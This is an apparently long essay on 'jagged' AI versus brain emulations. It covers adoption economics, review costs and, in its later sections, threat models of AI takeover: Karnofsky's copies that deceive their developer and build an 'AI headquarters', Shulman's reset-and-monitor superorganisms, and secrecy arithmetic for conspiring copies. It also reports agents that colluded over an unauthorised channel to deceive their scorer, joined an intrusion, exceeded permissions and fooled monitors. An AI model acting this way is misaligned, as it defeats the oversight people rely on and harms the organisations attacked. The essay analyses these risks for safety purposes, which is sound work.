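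Some researchers expect general AI to arrive this way. According to the Russian news report *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), five researchers at Google DeepMind describe a possible "Patchwork AGI", a network of specialised agents, models and software tools that pass tasks to each other. It might be cheaper than a single model that does everything, because each task could go to the cheapest system able to do it. They concede there is no convincing evidence yet of a network with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence.

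A patchwork of models works only if the models have different weaknesses. Adding a second model with skills (15, 1) to the first would leave the firm's writing skill at 1 and its competence at 1.9. Language models from different companies train on similar text and are good and bad at many of the same things. If no available model can learn on the job, combining ten of them won't give the firm that ability.

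Tools are more promising where someone can separate the weak step from the rest of the work. A calculator fixes bad arithmetic, and an image generator made better slides for models that could already summarise a book. Judging when a customer is about to leave is much harder to separate, because the agent has to notice that the customer might leave before it can pass the question on.

Imas and colleagues also hold people's skills fixed, although a coder whose job is at risk might learn to write. In their formula, going from (9, 1) to (9, 3) raises a coder's competence from 1.8 to 4.5, so someone working alone gains a lot by improving their weaker skill. Models can improve their weaker skills too, and a developer has to train a model only once to improve every copy, while people would have to learn one by one.

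### When every copy makes the same mistake

Shared weaknesses also make it harder for copies to check each other. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes making language models reliable by having several agents do each small step and accepting the answer they agree on. This works very well if their errors are independent. If each of five agents is wrong 5 percent of the time, a majority will be wrong only about 0.12 percent of the time.

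Voting works badly if the agents are copies with the same blind spots. If all five fail together on 4 percent of the steps and only their remaining errors are independent, the majority is still wrong 4 percent of the time. Voting has removed just one percentage point of error, and a thousand more copies would not remove the rest. Agreement between copies could also be harmful, because a manager who sees five identical answers may stop looking for mistakes.

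Copies of one em would have a similar problem. If an accountant who habitually overlooks one type of fraud were copied a million times, every copy would start out overlooking it, and asking another copy to audit the books wouldn't help. Some copies might learn to spot the fraud as their experiences diverged, but a firm that wanted an independent check would do better to rent an em of a different person.

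In Hanson's em economy, employers would choose most workers from copies of a few hundred or a thousand people. A serious fault in one popular original could affect every firm that used its copies. But there would be enough originals for employers to reduce this risk by dividing important work among several clans, each made up of copies of one person, even if one clan was slightly more productive than the others. For example, they would pay a little more for the second-best auditor because that auditor makes different mistakes.

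## How fast employers adopt an uneven worker

An em accountant and a language model both have blind spots. Managers know from long experience where accountants go wrong, but they have to find out where a language model does. This difference affects nearly every step from hearing about an artificial worker to relying on one.

### Hiring an em and hiring a language model

Suppose an insurer needs help with claims. It could interview an em of an experienced claims clerk, call some firms that already rent copies, and try one copy for a week. If that goes well, the insurer gives the em an account on its systems and a manager, who reads most of the em's letters at first and few later. Nobody has to redesign the clerk's job, because the em does all of it. When claims rise after a storm, the insurer runs forty more copies of that em, which already know the firm.

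With a language model, the insurer first has to split the clerk's job into tasks, such as looking up the policy, spotting a doctored invoice, calming an angry customer and writing the letter. It tests the model on each task, because a perfect score on letters is little evidence that the model can spot doctored invoices. Then it decides which tasks to hand over, who will check the results, and what the human clerks will do with the freed time. It should repeat the tests for each new version of the model, which may fail at different tasks.

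These tests need many cases. If a model makes no mistakes on 100 claims, the insurer can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 3 percent. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 percent, the insurer needs about 300 claims without a mistake, or 1,200 across four tasks. The same statistics apply to a human clerk, but an insurer can usually rely on an interview instead.

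In MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, Kate Kellogg, one of the researchers behind the "jagged frontier" paper, recommends an onboarding phase in which employees learn where the AI works well and where it doesn't, and get feedback on their own performance with it. Unlike ordinary onboarding, which teaches a new worker about the firm, this phase trains the staff who will use the AI.

### An experiment with 758 consultants

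That paper remains the best-known evidence of what happens when employees don't know where a model is weak. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They first tested each consultant's own ability, then assigned each to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

The work within the model's abilities involved thinking up a new product, analysing its market and writing persuasively about it. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), which summarises the published version, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more subtasks, worked about 25 percent faster, and produced work that graders rated about 32 percent better. The often-quoted 40 percent comes from the 2023 working paper. Consultants in the bottom half of the ability test improved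 by 31 percent and those in the top half by 11 percent.

The other assignment was a brand strategy case, in which the spreadsheet pointed to one answer and remarks in the interview notes to another.

| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60% |

The two groups with AI averaged 19 percentage points below the group without it. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and many consultants trusted its analysis. The introduction to prompting seems to have made things worse, perhaps by making people more confident in the tool.

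GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might well solve that case. The result still matters because the consultants were experienced, had incentives to do well, and were given a task close to their normal work. A firm that had tried GPT-4 only on product ideas would have had good reason to use it for brand strategy too.

Most later studies find that AI helps on average, but their results differ on whom it helps. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomised trials of 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Programmers with an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, with a standard error of 10 points, and the less experienced gained more. In more recent data from a software company, described below, junior and senior engineers gained by similar amounts. People did worse with AI in at least one other case, a trial in which experienced open-source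 programmers took 19 percent longer.

### Good on average

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, worked out what an employer should do when it can see only a tool's average quality. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answers at randomly scattered points. It estimates the answers between those points from the nearest ones, so it does badly in the middle of a wide gap.

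His illustration is a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 metres and 8 metres long. Long spans sag, and a cautious walker will cross only if the typical span is under 6 metres. The average span is 5 metres, which is within that limit, but the walker spends 80 percent of the crossing on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A benchmark that counts each span once therefore makes the bridge look safer than it is for the person crossing it.

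In the full model, there are *λ* known points per unit of length. The average gap is 1/*λ*, but the average task falls in a gap twice as long, because long gaps contain more tasks. Gans shows that the expected squared error is then 1/(3*λ*). If *q* is the largest error at which using the tool is still worthwhile, an employer who can't tell good answers from bad ones should adopt it only if

*q* ≥ 1/(3*λ*)

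The threshold *q* is low where mistakes are expensive or hard to spot. Until the model reaches the threshold, improving it has no effect on adoption. Once it does, the employer adopts it for everything at once. A model can therefore be improving a lot even when adoption is slow.

An employer who can see how reliable the model is on each task can use it where it is reliable and give the other tasks to people. By Gans's formula, this employer gets about a third of the value of an error-free tool at the point where an employer who can't see the model's reliability only breaks even. Gans expects employers to learn where the model is reliable slowly when tasks differ in many ways. Making the model bigger doesn't help them learn this, just as doubling the number of pylons would cut the spans to 1 and 4 metres but the walker would still spend 80 percent of the time on the long ones.

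The model isn't based on data, and its gaps are random. Real gaps are somewhat predictable, because language models tend to be weak where nobody has written the context down or where a computer can't score the work. An employer who knows this can roughly predict the gaps before running any tests. Employers could predict an em's gaps much better, because managers could use what they already know about people.

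### When checking stops paying

Checking a model's work takes up some of the time that the model saves. Suppose that a task takes an employee an hour and a model does it almost free, but makes a serious error with probability *e*. A review takes a share *r* of the hour saved. When the reviewer finds an error, the employee does the task by hand, which costs the whole hour. The reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors, and each missed error costs the firm *L* hours. The expected saving per task, in hours, is

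1 − *r* − *e*(1 − *m* + *mL*)

so delegation stops paying when the error rate reaches

*e*\* = (1 − *r*)/(1 − *m* + *mL*)

| Review time, as a share of the time saved | Reviewer catches every error | Misses one in ten, at 20 hours each | Misses one in ten, at 100 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 31% | 8.3% |
| 25% | 75% | 26% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 4.6% |
| 75% | 25% | 8.6% | 2.3% |
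| 90% | 10% | 3.4% | 0.9% |

If the reviewer catches every error, a firm can profitably use a model that is wrong half the time, even if reviews use up nearly half the saving. But if the reviewer misses some errors and each one loses the firm 100 hours, delegating with the same review is worthwhile only if the model errs less than 4.6 percent of the time, which rules out many long tasks.

If the model saves an hour on a task, a review takes half an hour, and a missed error loses the firm 20 hours, the firm should accept the work unchecked when the error rate is below 2.9 percent. It should review the work when the rate is between 2.9 and 17 percent, and keep the task for people when the rate is higher.

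Unevenness can even help a firm that knows where the errors are. For example, a model might be wrong 10 percent of the time on average across ten equally common kinds of task. A firm that knows only this average reviews everything and saves 0.21 hours per task. If the firm also knows that the model is wrong 2 percent of the time on nine kinds and 82 percent of the time on the tenth, it can accept the model's work on those nine without review, leave the tenth to people and save 0.54 hours per task. If the errors were spread evenly across the ten kinds, testing could not raise the saving above 0.21 hours.

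The same formula applies to an em, which makes mistakes too. But its manager can concentrate on the mistakes that such people usually make.

### How many firms use AI

The main source on AI adoption by American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18 percent of firms used AI in some part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. Large firms use it more, so firms with AI accounted for 32 percent of employment. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. If it kept rising at that rate, six percentage points a year, half of American firms would be using AI in early 2031, although new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate.

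Older figures are much lower mainly because the survey question was narrower. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group notes that it used to cover only AI used in producing goods or services, which left out firms that used AI only for customer service. The Federal Reserve (2026) dates the change to November 2025, so a series that combines the older and newer figures will show a false jump in adoption.

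Firms seem to predict their own adoption fairly well. The Federal Reserve found that about 9 percent of firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and about that many were using it by then. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI six months later, so firms weren't expecting a sudden change.

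Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18 percent of firms with the roughly 41 percent of people who reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. The two surveys count different things, and large employers account for part of the gap. But an employee who asks a chatbot to draft an email can also skip most of the insurer's steps, because the same person sets the task, checks the answer and takes the blame.

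*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. Among respondents at firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent said their firm was scaling up AI agents in at least one function, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller firms the share stayed at 22 percent. Large firms do each task more often, so testing an agent on a task is worth more to them for the same cost.

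The benefits have mostly gone to individuals rather than their firms. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent said it had added anything to their firm's operating profit, about the same as the year before. These figures are respondents' impressions and don't come from company accounts. Respondents also overestimated job cuts, with about twice as many predicting AI-related cuts in their workforce as reporting any a year later.

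### From more code to more software

Software is probably the field where AI is most widely used in everyday work, and its records are unusually detailed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of *pull requests*, proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its results are probably better than a typical firm's.

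Pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The announcement itself had little effect, but output rose about 12 percent when a programmer started using AI and then kept rising with use. In the main estimate, which removes changes that affected the whole company, AI accounts for a 1.46-fold increase. Even this estimate is uncertain, because programmers chose when to start using AI. Two stricter methods gave much smaller effects.

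The number of pull requests grew faster than the number of people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company responded in ways that the checking formula would predict:

- The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent.
- The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent.
- The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

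Reviews became cheaper, but people who approve work without comment presumably miss more. The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but that share is only a rough measure of quality. Some faults take years to show, and an AI reviewer may miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code. Spending on the main AI tool had reached $856 per programmer per month, or about $19 per pull request, so a careful review probably still cost more in engineers' time than in AI spending.

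However, a pull request isn't a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the effect of adopting every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

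| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links, because people still do much of the reviewing, combining and releasing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human work that follows, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy.

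Better tools have widened the gap between the growth in commits and the growth in releases. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent, more than a quarter as much. With agents added, releases rose only a sixth as much as commits.

App stores have also received more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps hasn't risen. The extra apps may be bad, or customers may not have found them yet. The data leave out software that firms write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their firm had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with AI.

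### The youngest workers

Recent graduates in office jobs are the obvious people to check for displacement by AI, because employers often give them the short, well-defined tasks that models do best. In an August 2026 update whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

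Whether AI caused this is disputed. Many of the jobs exposed to AI are in software, where firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. AI could also reduce junior hiring without doing junior workers' tasks. When every applicant can submit polished writing and working code, employers find it harder to tell who is good and may prefer people with a track record.

The review figures suggest another mechanism. A firm with more code than its reviewers can check wants people who can find the flaw in a plausible answer, and those people are usually experienced. That would help older workers at the expense of younger ones, until the firm runs out of experienced people because it hasn't trained new ones. Older workers would have no such protection from ems, because a firm could copy the best reviewer too.

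### Why the effects are still small

**Regulation** surely slows adoption in medicine and law, but it can't be the main explanation in software. Hardly anyone needs a licence to publish an app, yet releases still rose far less than coding did.

**Too little time** has passed for a fair judgement, since capable agents have existed for only a year or two. At the company that He and colleagues studied, programmers who had used AI for three months produced about 1.5 times as much as before, and those who had used it for nine months produced about twice as much. Many firms in a mid-2026 survey would still be near the start of that increase. But the programmers on GitHub already had the tools, and the gap between their commits and releases grew as the tools improved.

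**Ordinary organisational delay** is an explanation with good historical support. He and colleagues point out that the computers firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised work and taught new skills. In their data, AI raised output by 44 percent in code projects begun since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. The difference may be because older projects have more awkward procedures, or because the models are worse at old code.

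Unevenness is part of this explanation. Those early computers were superhuman at arithmetic and useless at nearly everything else in an office, so they did only part of each job and firms had to reorganise around them. A firm hiring an em would have far less to reorganise.

Comparing tasks inside the same firm helps separate the two, because the managers, the budget and the law are the same. If unevenness is the main obstacle, firms should hand over tasks quickly where errors do little harm or are easy to catch, and slowly elsewhere. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks they do. He argues that where agents succeed depends in large part on how harmful their errors are, and that tools which write research reports are more useful than agents that shop, because a bad report does less harm than a bad purchase. In McKinsey's survey, firms most often scale up agents in IT, knowledge management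 and software engineering. This is also consistent with unevenness being the main obstacle, though technical staff are also the keenest to try agents.

I think unevenness, and the reorganisation it requires, explains most of the gap between code and releases, but not why the use of apps is flat. Even if a thousand brilliant ems finished and released every half-written program on GitHub, people would have no more hours in which to use them.

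### A worker who could skip the steps

All this evidence is about workers that do part of a job. Toner describes, but doubts, the standard reply that adoption is slow only until there are drop-in workers, because firms then have nothing left to adapt. On this view, firms need the tests, reviews and redesigned jobs only while the product is unfinished, and we can learn very little from today's adoption figures about how fast the next stage will go.

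In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discuss whether such a worker could arrive suddenly. Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, worries that AI companies are working directly toward a system that learns new tasks from a few examples and is as robust as a person. They might train it almost entirely in simulations and on their own internal work. Outsiders would then see modest products for years before a flexible worker appeared without warning.

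Narayanan expects the opposite order. He thinks models will have to learn the unusual cases inside real organisations, and that customers won't willingly put up with the mistakes. He expects employers to redefine jobs around the tasks AI hasn't taken over, and the whole process to take decades. He says one thing that would change his mind is an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was far too slow and expensive to sell. Another is AI companies letting their own systems lead teams and handle procurement and large sums of money.

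There has been some movement towards the second. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research is roughly what Cotra would expect early on. But the estimate concerns the kind of work that models do best, so it is little evidence about procurement.

The drop-in argument is mostly right about ems. Hanson's model gives a rapid transition for machines with an even profile, which leaves no time for long trials, and ems wouldn't need them. The first employers would still be cautious, because they would have to buy hardware, protect their data from a worker that someone else could copy, and find out whether an em of a licensed surgeon is licensed. But a profession or a country can solve most of these problems once for all ems, while the insurer's tests of a language model are of little use to a hospital.

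For language models, the argument depends on how much of a job the model can do. If a model can do 95 percent of the clerk's job, someone still has to find the other 5 percent, catch the mistakes there and do that part by hand. A model that could do the whole job would remove all of this extra work at once, so adoption in that job could speed up sharply after years of slow progress. This would happen across the economy at the same time only if most jobs had the same last gap. The most likely shared gap is the inability to learn from experience.

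## What takeover would require of an uneven AI and of emulations

An insurer can have people do the 5 percent of a clerk's job that its language model can't do. An AI system trying to take control of human affairs would have to make up for the abilities it lacks itself, probably without anyone noticing. Whether it could depends on which abilities a takeover needs and which of those have substitutes.

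The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed abilities an AI could use to take over, and Holden Karnofsky summarises them in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Bostrom's AI can improve AI, break into software worldwide, manipulate people, make a fortune quickly, plan better than any human and develop weapons that overpower armies. These abilities go far beyond human ones, so an AI with any one of them could probably use it to get several of the others. A less extreme system would need at least the five abilities below, or something to replace them.

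| Ability | What could replace it |
|---|---|
| Planning over months, including concealment | A human conspirator's plan, or no plan if people hand over control themselves |
| Persuasion | Money or threats |
| Computer intrusion | Access that people have already granted |
| Coordination | Identical copies that act alike without consulting each other |
| Physical supply, such as power, chips and repairs | Robots or people, but somebody or something has to do the work |

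Persuasion and hacking are the easiest skills for an AI to do without in a takeover. Being bad at hacking matters little if a company has given the AI its passwords. Planning is harder to replace in a secret takeover, because something has to choose when to act and keep the preparations hidden until then. Every version of takeover requires physical supply, though the AI doesn't have to provide it itself.

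### How far ahead the first em project could get

Ems would have all five abilities at once, at about the human level, provided they had bodies or robots to control. Since no em would lack a skill its human opponents had, the outcome would depend on how many ems there were, how fast they ran and how loyal the copies were to one another.

Hanson considered this in *Emulations Go Foom*, a 2008 post in his debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether one project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. He expects dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, and one of them to eventually make an em that is clearly sane and cooperative. He doubts that the leader would be much more than a year ahead, because there are probably few ways to emulate a brain and rivals could soon copy the one that worked.

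The leader then has to make its ems cheaper. Hanson expects the first few orders of magnitude of cost reduction to come easily and further reductions to get hard quickly. As soon as an em costs less than some profession's wages, somebody starts selling ems, because the revenue is almost irresistible. Customers and regulators take months or years to accept them, and secrets leak in the meantime. The first project to make a working em may not be the first to sell one, or the first to make one very cheap. A leading country might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson thinks self-interest would still discourage it from devastating everyone else.

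He attributes small leads to information leaking between people. Humans got very far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees couldn't copy human inventions. Farmers and industrialists could copy each other, so their leads were much smaller.

Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that Hanson had underestimated what a project could do with its first cheap em. It would no longer need to hire engineers, because it could copy the ones it had. Shulman's follow-up post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, uses three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, *h* is the project's hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

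d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*)

The same equation shows what would happen to a rival with equal hardware. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, knowledge doubles at a steady pace, and a leader with four times its rival's knowledge keeps that ratio. If *e* rises only as the square root of *s*, the ratio shrinks. Suppose two projects start from almost nothing, one a year before the other. The earlier project has four times the other's knowledge when the later one is a year old, but only 1.23 times as much eight years after that. If *e* rises faster than *s*, the ratio grows without limit.

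Hanson expects easy gains to run out quickly, which corresponds to the square-root case. Shulman's best reply concerns *h*, because a government could give its project a large share of the country's server farms, an advantage rivals would lack.

Evidence from current AI supports Hanson on the size of leads so far. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to be four to seven months behind the leading closed models at computer intrusion, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of security task that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the current delay means that the leading closed models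 can complete tasks roughly two to three times as long as the best open ones can. AISI warns that this delay doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

The same four-month delay would give em engineers running at a thousand times human speed more than 300 subjective years to extend their lead. The first ems would probably be too expensive to run that fast, but if the cost fell enough, having a rival one year behind would no longer be reassuring.

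### Copies that act as one organism

A lead would be more dangerous if the leader's workers all wanted the same thing. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that competition would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related ems whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

The makers of an emulation would save it when it was loyal and well trained. They would test copies in staged situations, then run more copies for short periods, deleting each one before experience could change its values and replacing it with a fresh copy from the saved state. They could staff an entire army, bureaucracy or police force this way, with as many as one monitor for each of the other residents.

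This depends on ems that accept deletion. Shulman notes that some people already hold views that would allow it. Someone might regard being deleted and replaced by last night's copy as no worse than waking up with no memory of the evening. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. The survey question didn't cover dying so that an existing duplicate can carry on.

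To illustrate the danger, Shulman describes a first strike that would destroy an enemy completely but provoke retaliation that killed 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would find this terrible, but a superorganism might attack because it could replace its dead from saved copies once it had built new hardware. He also thinks that superorganisms could make peace easier to keep. Two distrustful countries could send joint teams of inspectors, with copies loyal to each side on every team, and reset the inspectors regularly so that neither country gained military secrets. In his view, superorganisms make it more likely that one group ends up ruling everyone, possibly with terrible values, and less likely that unlimited competition destroys what people care about.

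Hanson was unconvinced in their 2008 exchange, pointing out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He also argued that profit-seeking firms would scan people who stay sane and earn high wages, and that such people are unlikely to be pathologically loyal. His longer reply, Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, argues that workers with identical values can still coordinate badly, and that organisations of every kind enforce shared values much better on a small scale than on a large one. Resetting copies to one saved state also discards what they learned on different tasks, and it may be impossible to merge their experience into a single mind. Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits. He grants that ems copied from one trained worker would coordinate somewhat better than colleagues do now, but sees no reason for this to extend to a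 whole civilisation.

The loss of learning would matter greatly to a firm but much less to a police force, which can do much of its work from fixed instructions. For an em running a thousand times faster than a human, a week of real time is about 19 subjective years, long enough for copies in either organization to quarrel or change their minds. A fast conspiracy would therefore need frequent resets, and each new copy would need a briefing on what had happened since its original was saved. A slow conspiracy could keep the same loyal members throughout but would lose the advantage of speed.

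Ems would also keep human motives, including resentment. Yudkowsky doubted that a larger, faster population with normal human drives would put up with serving biological people for even a week. Hanson replied that his scenario doesn't require slavery, and asked why the poor should be expected to exterminate the rich. Shulman answered that most genocides of the past century involved robbing and murdering a disproportionately prosperous minority. Biological humans in the em economy would be in a similar position, as a small group living on what they own.

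*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a more recent version of Hanson's view, in which some ventures run by ems or other AI would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but humanity would do fine as long as each venture was a small part of the world. That argument holds if coups happen independently. But in Hanson's own scenario most ems descend from a few hundred people, so one clan might work in thousands of ventures and have the same grievance in all of them.

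### Several hundred million remote workers

Karnofsky applies similar reasoning to AI in general. He thinks that AI could defeat humanity without any superhuman ability, because it could come to rival people in numbers and resources. He assumes a system that can do anything a person could do working remotely, and works out how many copies its developer could run. If training takes 10³⁰ calculations and a copy needs 10¹⁴ per second, the computing used for training could run copies for a total of

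10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

That is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies running for a year each. The copies would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more hardware.

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI copies mostly behave well while people install them throughout the economy. Some recruit human allies or deceive the company that runs them, until they control servers and property that nobody can easily shut down. From this "AI headquarters" they build or gain control of enough equipment to win. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet.

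That comparison describes ems almost exactly. For an uneven AI, the equivalent number of workers depends on the task, so Karnofsky's figure can be too low for its best abilities and too high for its worst. If the 300 million copies are ten times as productive as a professional at finding flaws in software, they do the work of three billion professionals. If they are a hundredth as productive as a professional at managing a building project, they do the work of three million managers, and if they can't do some essential task at all, they do none of that work.

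His scenario relies heavily on some abilities that language models have been slow to acquire. The copies have to wait for years, remember what they have told their allies and keep a false story consistent. Having many copies also makes secrecy harder. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 0.1 percent chance of revealing the plan in a given week, the plan has a 37 percent chance of staying secret for that week. With a million copies, it has almost no chance. Identical copies may not fail independently, though, so a model that keeps a secret well in one place might keep it everywhere.

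Shulman's January 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applied his superorganism argument to intelligent software generally. The argument may fit language models better than emulations in one respect. By default, a language model's copies keep no memories of their conversations, so developers get short-lived workers without asking anyone to consent to deletion. However, the copies may share a set of habits rather than a goal, and different instructions can make them behave differently.

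### Strong at intrusion and persuasion, weak in the laboratory

For some individual abilities, the evidence is already quite good. AISI built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking full control, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The following month, AISI reported that a newer version had finished in six of ten attempts and had also completed a second simulated network that the earlier version had failed to complete.

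Real networks should be harder to attack. AISI gave the model its initial access, nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The last difference matters because low reliability holds back an AI much less when it can keep trying unnoticed. With a 30 percent chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 97 percent of the time. But if the first failure alerts a defender who closes the way in, the chance stays at 30 percent.

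AI is even better at persuasion, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift in agreement, minus the average shift among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

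| Persuader | Shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. No individual human beat the AI average by a statistically significant margin. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

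Hackenburg and colleagues also found that most of the AI's advantage came from writing faster and at greater length. The debaters took 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. An em of a debater would therefore gain much of the same advantage just by running faster. At a thousand times human speed, it could write 294 words in about half a second. It would know fewer facts than a language model but would have plenty of subjective time to look them up.

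Donating to a famous charity after a short chat is very different from helping an AI act against one's own society. The study is good evidence that AI could find sympathisers or sway a debate, but much weaker evidence that it could keep a conspirator loyal for a year.

An unplanned event in July 2026 provides the best evidence on coordination. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be working separately on a security test, but they communicated through an unauthorised channel and worked together for days to deceive the software that scored them. AFP reported in August that nearly 700 of them had joined an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

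Several hundred agents can therefore sustain a joint effort that no human ordered. However, the version of the inquiry posted on LessWrong quotes an agent that considered the activity malicious and refused to take part. A reader there criticised OpenAI for restricting the investigators' access, so the account may be incomplete. As far as anyone has established, the agents were trying to get better scores rather than lasting power.

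The evidence of weakness is clearest in physical work. In the one randomised trial of its kind, advice from language models did not significantly help novices to complete laboratory work. The models dated from mid-2025, and the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But it suggests that knowing the theory was no longer the main obstacle for beginners. They still had to handle the materials correctly and recognise when something had gone wrong, much like Toner's husband with his home-made equipment.

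### Gaps as protection

An uneven AI still needs human help, and it is likely to make visible mistakes before it can do without that help. Developers can study the mistakes and improve their safeguards. An AI that overestimates itself might also attempt a takeover long before it has a chance of success. Models have been poor at recognising what they don't know, so they might also be poor at judging whether a takeover would work.

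This is an advantage over ems. A competent em could, like a human adult, keep quiet, imagine what its overseers suspect and wait for a better moment. Its makers might get no warning between building the first sane em and the first treacherous one.

Hanson draws a similar conclusion about AI software. He thinks it improves gradually, so the risk of a sudden leap is low and people who worry about it can reasonably wait for clearer signs of trouble. Karnofsky doubts that signs would be enough, because he expects scattered incidents that don't persuade the world to stop using AI. There were also warnings before many civil wars, but people went from peace to fighting very quickly once they saw a chance of winning together.

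The evidence so far partly supports both of them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), written before the Hugging Face intrusion, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme action to gain long-term power. The report also found that the most advanced models still did their difficult reasoning in ordinary language, which a monitor can read, and that monitoring systems in actual use had caught many harmful actions. But monitoring varied in quality, and agents could sometimes fool it.

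The July intrusion took longer to notice than it should have. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. Somebody also has to trace such a warning to its cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst. Companies would then learn much more from early failures than if they repaired each one in isolation.

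### Gaps as a danger

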